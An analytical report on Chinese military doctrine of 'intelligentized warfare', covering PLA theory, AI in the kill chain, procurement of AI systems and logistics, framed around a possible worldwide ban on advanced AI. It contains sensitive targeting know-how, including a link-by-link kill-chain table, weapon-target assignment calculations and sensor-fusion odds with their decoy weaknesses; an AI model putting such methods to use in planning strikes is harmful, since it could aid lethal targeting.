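# Intelligentized Warfare and the Military Cost to China of a Worldwide Ban on Advanced AI

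## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is Chinese military writers' term for the kind of war they expect once artificial intelligence (AI) is used throughout command, weapons and information networks. Some English-language analyses, such as *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), use "intelligent warfare" instead. The term covers technologies ranging from software that detects ships in radar images, which is now ordinary, to combat networks that direct and improve themselves, which no military has fielded. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would prohibit some of these technologies but leave many alone, so the military cost to China depends first on which ones its armed forces are trying to build.

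The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and covers every service, including the navy, the air force and the rocket force. It answers to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, describes three layers of doctrine. The party leadership sets out a general theory of war and defence, the commission issues strategic guidelines that fit it, and operational concepts follow from the guidelines. The PLA has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so the report treats the written concepts as the best available indication of how it would fight. That seems right, but it means that outsiders' knowledge of intelligentized warfare comes mostly from officers' writings, with very little evidence from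 PLA operations.

### Three stages at once

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives the PLA modern ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles. Informatization links weapons, sensors and headquarters through digital networks. Intelligentization adds AI to the weapons, the networks and decision-making. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai notes that Beijing has never explicitly defined the three terms, and considers informatization similar to the American concept of network-centric warfare.

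Informatization grew out of watching the United States fight. After the Gulf War of 1991, Jiang Zemin and his strategists concluded that networked precision strike was a revolution for which China was badly prepared, above all in a conflict over Taiwan. Burke and colleagues trace China's strategic guidelines from "local wars under modern, high-tech conditions" in 1993 to "local wars under informatized conditions" in 2004 and "informatized local wars" in 2015. The last change in wording is small but important, because it treats information technology as the main instrument for waging and winning the war rather than as a condition that the PLA has to cope with. None of the guidelines that Burke and colleagues list mentions intelligentized warfare.

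PLA writers tie these stages to a theory of how war changes over time. In an article on "war design", the PLA Daily (2019), the military's official newspaper, defined a "form of war" as a historical phase marked mainly by the technology of its principal weapons. In this theory, a new form has arrived once equipment, the organization of forces and the way they fight have all fundamentally changed. Equipment changes first and drives the other changes. The earlier forms are war with cold weapons, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war, and intelligentized war would be the fifth. Hsieh (2020) judged in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article for a Taiwanese air force journal, that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and experimenting.

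At a plenum (a full meeting of its Central Committee) in 2020, the party made the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization its policy for building the armed forces. Under this policy, the armed forces pursue all three stages together instead of finishing one before starting the next. The policy still stands. A defence ministry spokesman repeated the formula on 7 August 2026, as the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国国防部：加快供给先进战斗力 逐步构建智能化军事体系*.

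PLA writing suggests two reasons for pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. The first is that AI is of little use without the networks beneath it, so informatization has to continue for intelligentization to work. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (roughly, "Striving to be first on the intelligentized track"), a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November, warns that the most advanced intelligent equipment is a "technological ornament" if data do not flow and trained people are missing (Zhang, 2026). The second reason is the fear of arriving late, discussed below. China has already made marked progress with mechanization and informatization, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick of Georgetown University and others, cited in *共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* in United Daily News.

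### From a theorists' term to party policy

Chinese officers were thinking in terms of intelligentized warfare by the mid-2010s at the latest, according to Toyo Keizai. Official language lagged behind. In the 2015 defence white paper, the government wrote only that weapons were becoming "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned", a phrase quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. By early 2019, according to Eastwood's *中共的「智能化作戰」概念發展* (2019), PLA theorists were writing about "intelligentized operations" and "contests of algorithms", which they hoped would give them a clearer picture of the battlefield and an advantage in understanding it. But most of the research at that time went into hardware such as autonomous tanks.

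The term reached an official document in July 2019, when the State Council Information Office published *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The white paper described war as evolving faster towards its informatized form, with intelligentized warfare only "on the horizon".

In 2020 the PLA's National Defense University published a new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for officers. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) argues that this edition made intelligentized warfare doctrine and the dominant model of future conflict. That is probably too strong. Mayer's piece is a short commentary by a doctoral student, a textbook is not an order, and the party's own statements since then have continued to pair informatization with intelligentization. In his report to the 2022 party congress, for instance, Xi told the armed forces to study and master the characteristics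 and laws of "informatized and intelligentized warfare", a line that *智能化战争时代，得“智权”者得未来* (Xie) takes as its starting point. The instruction to study this kind of war implies that the PLA has not yet settled how to fight it.

The PLA is still studying intelligentized warfare. New Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026, and Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reports that they require research into the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized war. Tang also cites complaints in the PLA Daily about military theorists, including that they set their own agendas and exaggerate their results. A striking article in a Chinese military journal may therefore not reflect an actual plan.

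Xi's most recent major statement came on 30 July 2026, when he presided over a study session on military modernization for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further development of the network information system "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". In Xinhua's Chinese text, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), the word for "intelligent" in that last phrase is 智能化, the same word as in "intelligentized warfare". Xi tied this to the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, and repeated the demand that the PLA meet its 2027 goals. He named combat capability as the test of the effort and insisted on the party's absolute leadership of the armed forces.

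Articles in the PLA Daily that autumn argued the theme more forcefully. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), from 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies use them, force changes in how they fight, often against the will of commanders. On 12 November, China Military Online published a longer article, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of the intelligentized evolution of combat systems"), in which Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng explain why and how they expect combat systems to change. This article is the most complete recent statement of the theory, and much of what follows draws on it.

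No Chinese law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare. Toyo Keizai offers as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at the National Defense University. Translated from the magazine's Japanese, Li's definition is an integrated war that rests on an "internet of things" system (a network of connected devices and sensors) and uses intelligentized weapons and matching methods of fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The definition does not specify how capable the AI must be, or how much of the fighting it must do, before a war counts as intelligentized.

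Official policy is fairly short on detail. It calls for developing the three stages together, putting unmanned and intelligent technology to military use, building an intelligentized system step by step, and finding out how such wars are won. The more vivid predictions come from individual writers. Xie predicts a struggle for "control of intelligence" (制智权), by analogy with control of the air. *Chinese Cognitive Domain Warfare* (2020), from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, relays an article from several Chinese government journals whose author expected that "human fighters will fade away from the first line of fighting", leaving machines to fight people or one another. Xi's July remarks contain no such forecast.

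Other Chinese scholars doubt that AI will bring a new form of war. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, describe the AI of that time as a tool that processes data according to definite rules. They argue that it makes individual units better and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces organize themselves in looser and more resilient networks, and speeds up decisions, but that the result is still informatized war. They also expect AI to strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without upsetting the nuclear balance.

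This disagreement affects how much a ban would set China back militarily. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, finds that in the PLA's debate, the shift from informatized to intelligentized war is seen as potentially revolutionary, depending on how far AI technology develops. If Jia and Wang are right about present technology, a halt to further progress would leave China with the improvements that current AI offers but deny it any revolution that more advanced AI might have brought.

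### The kinds of AI involved

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognising ships in radar images, while general-purpose AI can do many kinds. For example, a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can summarise an intelligence report, write software and draft a plan of attack, though nobody built it specifically for any of them.

Both kinds must be trained, which means that computers adjust the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. Training the largest general-purpose models takes huge data centres weeks or months. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs. Each use takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for training, though millions of uses add up.

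Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes such models. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* describes university researchers in China who build "military" language models on top of them to turn intelligence from many sources into assessments, recommendations and early warnings for commanders.

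### How PLA writers expect to win

Chinese strategists' theory of victory starts from the view that modern wars set one complex network against another, and that the contest between the networks decides the outcome more than any duel between ships or tanks does. Burke and colleagues call this system-of-systems confrontation. In 2005 Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, told the PLA to master it. For example, a destroyer's long-range missiles may depend on a satellite or an aircraft to find the target, a data link to carry the position and a headquarters to give the order. An enemy who cuts the link leaves the ship undamaged but unable to hit anything beyond its own radar range. The PLA therefore studies how to strike key nodes so that the opposing force stops working as a whole.

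Burke and colleagues report that PLA planners want superiority in the information, air and maritime domains, and rank information first because the others depend on it. They don't expect to hold superiority throughout a campaign, and think it would be enough to have it during the critical phases.

Speed matters in this theory because, when each side is trying to break up the other's network, the side that notices, decides and coordinates sooner can strike the vital points before they move or before the other side hits back. Chinese writers describe this process with the American "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), also known as the Boyd cycle after the air force officer John Boyd. Informatization was supposed to shorten the loop, but it also partly slowed it down. Sheng and colleagues explain that networks now deliver enormous quantities of data in real time, and that people working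 by hand have become the bottleneck.

Sheng and colleagues claim that algorithms already match or surpass people at some recognition, route-planning and plan-drafting tasks. They want such algorithms in every part of the decision loop, including the kill chain that runs from finding a target to striking it. They also have two more ambitious ideas. The first is to speed up command, since passing reports up to a traditional headquarters and orders back down takes time. Commanders would decide beforehand on the rules of engagement, the limits of authority and how forces will cooperate, and many "micro decision centres" would then sense, judge and act in parallel within those rules. The second is that combat systems should keep learning. Sheng and colleagues expect these systems to update their data and algorithms throughout the war, so that an early advantage soon wears off and the side that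 adapts faster pulls further ahead the longer the fighting lasts.

In these accounts, people still have a role in war, but it changes. At present a human "in the loop" approves each step. Sheng and colleagues foresee a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and perhaps eventually one "outside the loop". Iida finds that PLA writers expect AI and human officers to share decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. The Japanese version of Iida's study, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), adds that these writers imagine unmanned systems doing most of the fighting at the front while people move to the rear to decide strategy and direct campaigns.

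It would be a mistake to read all of this as one programme on one timetable. Sheng and colleagues expect three phases:

- AI goes into the existing structure and improves parts of it, while the army collects data and learns to trust the machines.
- Once AI is in wide enough use, the structure itself changes, with flatter organization, partial autonomy and units that mix several domains.
- The combat system senses, decides, cooperates and evolves largely by itself, under rules and supervision that people impose.

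They give no dates for any of this. Much of the work on parts of the existing structure can use kinds of narrow AI that armies already have, but a combat system that evolves by itself would need considerably more advanced AI.

The theory has weaknesses, several of which its own advocates acknowledge. Dense connections make a force faster but also more fragile. An enemy can poison the data, attack the command links or fool the sensors, and one failure may spread quickly through a system that acts on its own. Nobody can fully explain why a complex model recommends what it does. Sheng and colleagues call for human checkpoints in the decision chain and an automatic handover to people whenever the machine's confidence is low, but each pause gives up some of the speed that intelligentized warfare is meant to provide. Giving authority to thousands of small decision centres is also hard to reconcile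 with the party's insistence on absolute control, and Mayer reads the 2020 textbook as favouring AI for faster *centralized* decisions. PLA writers have not settled whether they want decisions to be centralized or dispersed.

### The mind as a battlefield

Several PLA theorists also count the minds of the people in charge of a weapons network among the targets, which is what the "cognitive domain" in Li's definition refers to. Iida reports that PLA writers expect the battlefield to extend into a "virtual space" that includes the cognition of national leaders and commanders. An attack on cognition tries to change what the other side perceives or believes, so that it decides badly, decides too late or loses the will to fight.

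The everyday version of this is propaganda with better tools. For the PLA exercises around Taiwan at the turn of 2026, United Daily News cites figures from the island's National Security Bureau of more than 19,000 contentious social media messages in five days and 799 sets of abnormal accounts. Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence researcher, sees much wider use of AI-generated images in these exercises than in earlier ones. The bureau's figures don't show how many minds the messages changed.

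Some foreign analysts put cognition at the centre of the concept. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, the Japanese colonel Takagi argues that Beijing means to use intelligentized warfare to bring Taiwan under its control without a conventional war. He notes that few studies of the subject dwell on the cognitive side, so his view is a minority one. Official statements give it little direct support, since Xi's remarks in July dealt with unmanned technology, networks and training.

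"Control warfare" (控制战) is even less clearly defined. Toyo Keizai presents it as a third type of operation that intelligentized warfare will require. The name suggests steering an opponent's systems and choices rather than destroying or disrupting them, as older methods would. The concept may derive from what Burke and colleagues call "war control", the idea that a side with information dominance can govern the scope and scale of a conflict and stop it at a point that suits its political aims. Neither Xi in July nor the defence ministry in August used the term "control warfare", and it is safest to treat it as a theorists' concept for now.

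### The hope of leaping ahead

The PLA is still completing its networks, but it is staking a lot on the stage after them, partly because of the theory of forms of war. According to the theory, if war changes in kind, strength in the old kind loses much of its value, and a country that was behind can come out a generation ahead. Takagi fears that the United States may own the best equipment of an era that is ending. He compares American information-age weapons to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German armour went around in 1940.

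Zhang makes the same point to PLA readers with more urgency. He compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first. He writes that those who take the new fields early will define the future, and that anyone even slightly late will hardly get another chance to "overtake on the bend". Sheng and colleagues similarly claim that the faster learner keeps extending its lead.

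I̶t is an appealing argument, though it proves less than its advocates would like.

The United States is working on military AI too, so China is not the only country that could gain an advantage from the shift to intelligentized warfare. According to criteria the PLA Daily set out in 2019, a new form of war begins with new equipment but also requires changes in organization and methods. Zhang admits that some units have received intelligent platforms but still plan and command with a mechanized-war mindset.

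The PLA's interest in AI may also come from its own weaknesses. The Takshashila Institution argues that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for missing combat experience and immature doctrine, and that this may hide deeper problems in training, cooperation between the services and campaign design. Hardly any serving officer has commanded in a major war, and software that assesses the situation and proposes options might supply some of the judgement that officers otherwise gain in battle. United Daily News reports that researchers at Georgetown University expect AI decision aids to offset this lack of experience.

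Military AI needs training data that is hard to get. United Daily News notes that such systems require large quantities of classified images and of the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, little of which is on the internet, and that an army with limited combat experience has little such data of its own. Exercises and simulations can supply some of the missing data if they are realistic. Zhang calls for realistic training, arguing that intelligent systems will not turn into combat power if they stay in the laboratory and the exhibition hall and never face a determined opponent in exercises.

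## AI in command and targeting

PLA researchers focus most of their published AI work on the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. This fits a theory of victory that favours whoever notices, decides and strikes sooner. CNA (2026), an American research organization, notes that Chinese analysts often describe the capabilities they want relative to American ones. This implies that China needs to complete its kill chain faster than the United States can complete its own.

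The PLA is adding AI to the command information systems it has been building under informatization. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes decades of consistent investment in these systems and in the cyber and electronic weapons that would disrupt an enemy's.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, is the fullest recent survey of the AI research. It reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The academic articles came from 16 Chinese journals. PLA institutions publish some of them, and PLA-affiliated researchers often write for the others. Many of the journals don't offer full text online, so the team sometimes had only an abstract or a summary. The team also could not tell which articles mattered most, because they were too new for citation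 counts to be a useful guide.

The bigger limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does in practice. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up the decision loop, and no evidence of concrete applications. Their survey is therefore good evidence of what Chinese military researchers are working on, but much weaker evidence of what a missile brigade can do today.

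### The links of the kill chain

PLA Daily (2021) divided the chain for precision strikes into four steps (find and identify, track and monitor, strike, assess), with command and control involved in all of them. Wang and colleagues sort the research into finer categories. The table uses their categories, plus damage assessment, to show what AI would do at each link.

| Link | Data that go in | What the AI does | What comes out |
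|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar returns, satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals | Separates possible objects from background and jamming | Detections with positions |
| Classify | Images, radar signatures, emissions, flight patterns | Compares each detection with known types | A label, such as "destroyer", and a confidence score |
| Track | Successive detections, often from several sensors | Links detections of the same object and estimates its motion | Course, speed and predicted position |
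| Target | Tracks, weapon characteristics, known defences | Ranks targets, plans the weapon's path and guides its final approach | An aim point and a flight path |
| Predict intent | Tracks, formations, emissions, past behaviour | Estimates what the other side is about to do | A ranking of threats |
| Decide | All of the above, plus orders, rules of engagement and weapon stocks | Compares possible actions | A recommended plan, or an order |
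| Assess | Images and signals from after the strike | Compares them with the picture before it | An estimate of damage and of the need to strike again |

Detection suits ordinary machine learning because designers can define the task precisely and check the answers. The RAND survey includes papers on spotting small objects from drones, recognising radar jamming and identifying an enemy radar's operating mode. The mode matters because a radar that switches from searching to tracking may be about to guide a missile. Detection fails when the enemy hides, jams the sensor or fills the scene with decoys. Engineers can make a detector more sensitive, but then it raises more false alarms.

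When targets are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In a stretch of sea with 1,000 civilian ships and five warships, a classifier that gets 95 per cent of each kind right would flag nearly all the warships but also about 50 civilian ships, so roughly ten in every eleven alarms would be false. Chinese researchers are working on several parts of this problem, including recognising aircraft groups and flight patterns and enhancing murky underwater images. Better algorithms help, and so does a second sensor of a different kind.

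Tracking software mostly has to match the ship in one image to a ship that another sensor detected perhaps twenty minutes earlier, and it can mix up two ships whose paths cross between observations. Wang and colleagues found studies on ship tracking, on deep learning for tracking, and on drones that follow a target on their own. If the track is interrupted, the attacker can lose the target even though every earlier step worked.

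The target link covers both getting the weapon to the right place and choosing what to hit. Chinese papers on the first job deal with missile trajectories, terminal guidance and the limits on what a missile's seeker can keep in view. On the second, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that future battlefields will contain too many targets, with relations too complicated, for traditional selection methods to handle. They compare six types of method and recommend linking targets to missions dynamically and using simulation to check the assumed relations among targets. Checking these relations is sensible because analysts may know where a command post is without knowing which backup would take over from it, and a strike plan that assumes there is no backup will greatly overstate the strike's effect.

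Wang and colleagues cite only one study on intent, from 2022, before the period they reviewed. In it, four researchers at the PLA Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting what unmanned systems are about to do, for example telling a reconnaissance drone from an attack drone or a decoy so that defenders don't waste missiles. This is harder than recognition because intent is hidden in an opponent's mind or control software, and the opponent has every reason to mislead. Patterns that a model learns from peacetime patrols may also disappear as soon as a war starts.

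Many more of the papers concern decisions about fire planning, where to deploy forces, missions that cross several domains, air combat command and which countermeasures to use against jamming. Most of these are planning problems with a stated goal, and a computer can compare far more plans than a staff can. The plans go wrong if the stated goal leaves out something the commander cares about, or if the enemy does something the planner's model doesn't include.

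Wang and colleagues have no separate category for damage assessment, though their bibliography includes a paper on assigning drones to ground targets according to such assessments. The omission is a little surprising, because a satellite image may show a hole in a ship's deck but not whether its radar still works. An attacker who can't tell will either waste missiles on a ship that is already out of action or leave a dangerous one alone.

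Moderate error rates compound along the chain. If seven links each worked nine times out of ten and failed independently, the whole chain would succeed less than half the time. Human checks catch some errors but take time.

### A ship under the old process and the new one

Take an invented case. During a war, a long-range radar on the Chinese coast detects a large ship several hundred kilometres out to sea.

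In a traditional process, the radar operator reports the contact to a headquarters. Analysts there compare it with civilian ship-tracking signals and the latest satellite images, and ask for a reconnaissance aircraft if they are still unsure. Other staff keep the track up to date. Once the analysts are confident the contact is a warship, planners look it up in the strike plan, which already names the unit responsible, such as a coastal missile brigade. The brigade prepares its shot and a commander approves it. After the missiles land, someone has to request new images. If the brigade has moved or run out of missiles, much of the planning starts again.

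The ship is moving all this time. At 30 knots it covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so if nobody has observed it since the first report, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle is only about 67 square kilometres. Because the search area grows with the square of the delay, fast targeting matters much more against ships and mobile launchers than against an airfield.

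Gao and Chen, two air defence brigade officers in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a different process in the PLA Daily in January 2025. They called it "order-dispatch" (订单派单), a phrase Chinese readers would know from ride-hailing and delivery apps. In Wang and colleagues' translation, headquarters would publish a live list of targets without assigning weapons to them in advance. A decision-support system would then estimate what each available weapon could do to each target, assign the strikes, connect the units involved and close the kill chain "autonomously".

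For the ship, software would combine the radar contact with other sensor reports, label it a probable destroyer and add it to the target list. It would then check which launchers, aircraft and submarines are in range, assign the task to one of them and keep sending it the ship's updated position. If that unit dropped out, the software would pick another. After the strike, it would use new sensor data to either take the ship off the list or put it back.

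Operations researchers have studied the matching step as a mathematical problem since at least the 1950s. Suppose headquarters gives the ship a value of 10 and its escort a value of 8. A shore-based missile has a 60 per cent chance of disabling the ship and a 50 per cent chance of disabling the escort. An aircraft has a 50 per cent chance against the ship but only 10 per cent against the escort. Firing the missile at the ship and sending the aircraft against the escort gives an expected gain of 10 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.8. Swapping the targets gives 10 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 9. Using both against the ship gives 8. With hundreds of targets and weapons, there are too many combinations to work through by hand, but software can find a good answer quickly without a general-purpose model. The answer depends on the values and probabilities entered, and the PLA has little combat data for estimating the probabilities.

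The commander's role is less clear. The passage that Wang and colleagues translate describes software "autonomously assigning strike tasks" and doesn't mention a person approving them. Yet the same newspaper, the PLA Daily, has repeatedly insisted on human command authority, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, the essay treats this as evidence of an institutional commitment, but not of what officers privately believe. The two accounts would be compatible if software did the matching and a commander approved the result. Most of the time saved would then come from the staff work before the approval.

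The PLA has tried at least one system resembling order-dispatch in an exercise. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) reports that the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state arms maker Norinco, sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, devised strike plans, passed firing information to the units and carried out follow-up strikes. This complicates RAND's finding that nothing concrete had appeared in PLA publications, because the PLA was already trying out such a system by early 2025. But an exercise with a new commercial product is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who jams the drones and plants decoys.

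### Combining data from several domains

Dispatching orders requires a common picture of the battlefield, which the PLA doesn't reliably have. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese researchers want to end the isolation of each domain's intelligence systems, which leaves no commander able to see the whole battlefield. The remedy is data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one estimate.

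Fusion software first puts the reports on a common clock and map. It then works out which reports concern the same object and weighs them by how reliable each source is. Suppose that one in ten large ships in an area is a warship, so the odds that a given ship is a warship are 1 to 9. A satellite image that is four times as likely if the ship is a warship raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. If a listening station then picks up a radar signal that is nine times as likely to come from a warship, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. With the radar signal alone, the probability would have been 50 per cent.

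The multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent, and an enemy can prevent that. A decoy with the right shape and transmitter would fool both sensors at once, making the software more confident in a false identification. Some PLA authors in the RAND survey also warn that fake signals, maps and videos could create a new kind of fog of war for AI systems.

Even a modest scenario involves many sensors. *Kill chain design methodology for area air defense scenarios* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its "red" side 15 tracking radars: six on the ground, two on destroyers, six on fighters and one on an early-warning aircraft. A regional command centre and separate centres for land, air and sea sit above them, in addition to the missile units' mobile command posts. Each radar has its own errors and blind spots, and an enemy can attack each link between them.

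Much of the Chinese research therefore looks at how to get more data through a communications link, cut delays, detect malicious interference and keep working when connections drop. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that adequate communication is still a significant challenge for the PLA. More capable software on the sensors could ease the problem, because a drone that can recognise a ship by itself can send a few numbers instead of a video stream. Small, specialised models may be enough for this.

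### Decision support and language models

A decision-support system assesses a situation and proposes options, and a human commander gives the order. Such systems existed long before language models, and many still rely on databases, simulations and optimization of the kind in the ship example. A language model lets such a system work with text, for example by checking a draft order against the regulations or turning a commander's spoken question into a database search.

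PLA writers have been fairly cautious about AI in command and targeting. According to the Takshashila Institution, a PLA Daily article assigned ChatGPT basic tasks such as data analysis, decision support and language processing. The institution also cites Wang Ronghui, a PLA scholar who argues that working with machines makes fighting more efficient but that winning still takes human initiative and creativity.

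Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, and the RAND survey found that many PLA researchers worry about them. PLA authors also warn of "information cocoons", in which officers stop looking at sources and explanations that the system doesn't present. Some scholars fear errors that no human would make, which users may miss because they are unfamiliar, whereas colleagues can usually recognise a staff officer's misreading of a report.

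Decision support may also appeal to the PLA for political reasons. PLA writers remain torn between delegating decisions and keeping them under central political control, as RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) also finds. Software that lets a headquarters handle more decisions, or keeps a junior commander's options within approved limits, might seem to avoid this problem. But it would leave units helpless if they lost contact with headquarters and had never learned to act alone.

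CW Pakistan (2026) reports that the PLA has gone further and deployed an AI agent for decision support at battalion level, citing a 12 March paper by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology and others. Huang et al. suggest that it may be the first autonomous command tool in frontline use anywhere. These claims call for some scepticism because the developers are describing their own system. They have built it into a command platform "capable of supporting" battalion operations, which falls well short of showing that battalions rely on it.

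Senior PLA officers still write about automated decisions as a goal. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA described an article in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wrote that the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to create optimal plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. In the same journal, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more modest goal, closer to what current systems can do. They suggested strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

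### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices are a useful check on the journals, because a unit that requests a system has a budget and a purpose for it. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of PLA requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. It finds that the PLA is pursuing AI in every domain, and that the technologies it seeks include decision-support systems, tools that improve sensors, and algorithms for data fusion. An article by the same researchers, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, mentions tests of AI for tracking ships and for acquiring targets on land, at sea and in space. The journals cover largely the same subjects, which makes it less likely that they reflect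 only academic fashion.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA draws on civilian AI, using 2,857 AI-related contract award notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, according to CSET. Each award shows that a supplier agreed to provide something a unit had requested, so the PLA has gone well beyond theorizing. But an award doesn't show that the product worked, that soldiers use it or that it held up in a realistic exercise. The data also cover only the notices that the PLA was willing to publish.

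Later requests specify particular language models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from April 2026, cites one for a DeepSeek-based command-and-control system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Another request was for flight-path analysis and image comparison. The demand also extends beyond targeting. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence.

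The DeepSeek request is the clearest sign of how the PLA might use a general-purpose model in command. The model would most likely translate an officer's instructions into tasks and report back in plain language, while specialised software handles navigation and collision avoidance. This is a guess based on how engineers usually build such systems. They usually don't use a language model to steer a vehicle, because it would be slow and unreliable.

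CSET finds that the PLA is also seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American processors. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to InternetUA. Some of the chips may be meant for running existing models, so these efforts alone do not show that the PLA is building large models of its own.

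### Logistics

The PLA's use of AI is furthest along in logistics. Chinese media give much more detail about logistics than about weapons, although the journals contain far more studies of weapons. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using it to run warehouses, and they are moving towards fully automated "smart warehouses" that can fill urgent requests quickly.

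Most of the logistics work is forecasting and optimization. One paper predicts how much fuel aircraft will need, so planners can position it in advance. Another forecasts when container trucks will reach a port. In maintenance, researchers use sensor data to estimate how long parts such as the bearings in navigation equipment will last, so mechanics can replace them before they fail. All of this work relies on narrow AI of a kind commercial firms already use. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow from China's automated factories and its large market for self-driving vehicles.

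The journals also contain more speculative ideas. Tang Xueqin and others at the engineering university of the Joint Logistics Support Force imagine humanoid robots that deliver supplies to dangerous places and repair equipment in the field, perhaps carrying 3D printers to make the parts. They concede that energy supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms are obstacles. If the robots ever worked, they would help the PLA with its longstanding lack of a professional maintenance force.

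Tang and colleagues describe the speed of logistics as a bottleneck for rapid strikes over large areas. This seems right, because assigning a missile to a ship in seconds is no use if the launcher is empty, and reloading hundreds of launchers depends on trucks, cranes and stocks. Forecasting software could speed up logistics without any advance in the most capable models. But enemy action would make the forecasts less reliable, because fuel use and breakdowns during a blockade or missile attack would be very different from those in peacetime records.

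### Which links need more than narrow AI

Wang and colleagues argue that existing AI is well suited to the first two steps of the OODA loop, observing and orienting, which include identifying and classifying possible targets. Tactical decisions and the actions that follow from them may need robust "world models", which are internal pictures of how things work that let a system predict the results of its actions. In the RAND paper, these models could cover physics, cause and effect, and the ethical and social side of risk. Because current systems lack robust world models, Wang and colleagues conclude that automating the decision steps "will likely require a step change in the quality of AI". They make an exception for targeting actions that are clear enough for existing systems.

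On this view, narrow AI is enough to find, classify and track the ship in the example, and to guide a missile to it. It is probably also enough to match weapons to a list of targets that people have approved, and to do most damage assessment, since comparing images is a recognition task. This extends the RAND distinction slightly. Predicting intent is only partly a task for narrow AI. Telling a decoy from an attack drone is close to classification, but working out what an enemy admiral plans to do next is not. Decisions vary in a similar way. Warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the situation is simple and there is no time to ask a person. Whether to attack a ship that may be a hospital ship, when an error could widen the war, is a different kind of decision.

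However, Wang and colleagues based the step-change claim on the AI of late 2025, when they considered large language models limited and brittle at making decisions. General-purpose models have become considerably stronger since then, so the RAND judgement is not a reliable description of what the best models of late 2026 can do. These models can probably take on more of the planning, such as comparing several courses of action, looking for flaws in each and revising a plan when new information arrives. That would shorten the decision step even if an officer still made the final choice.

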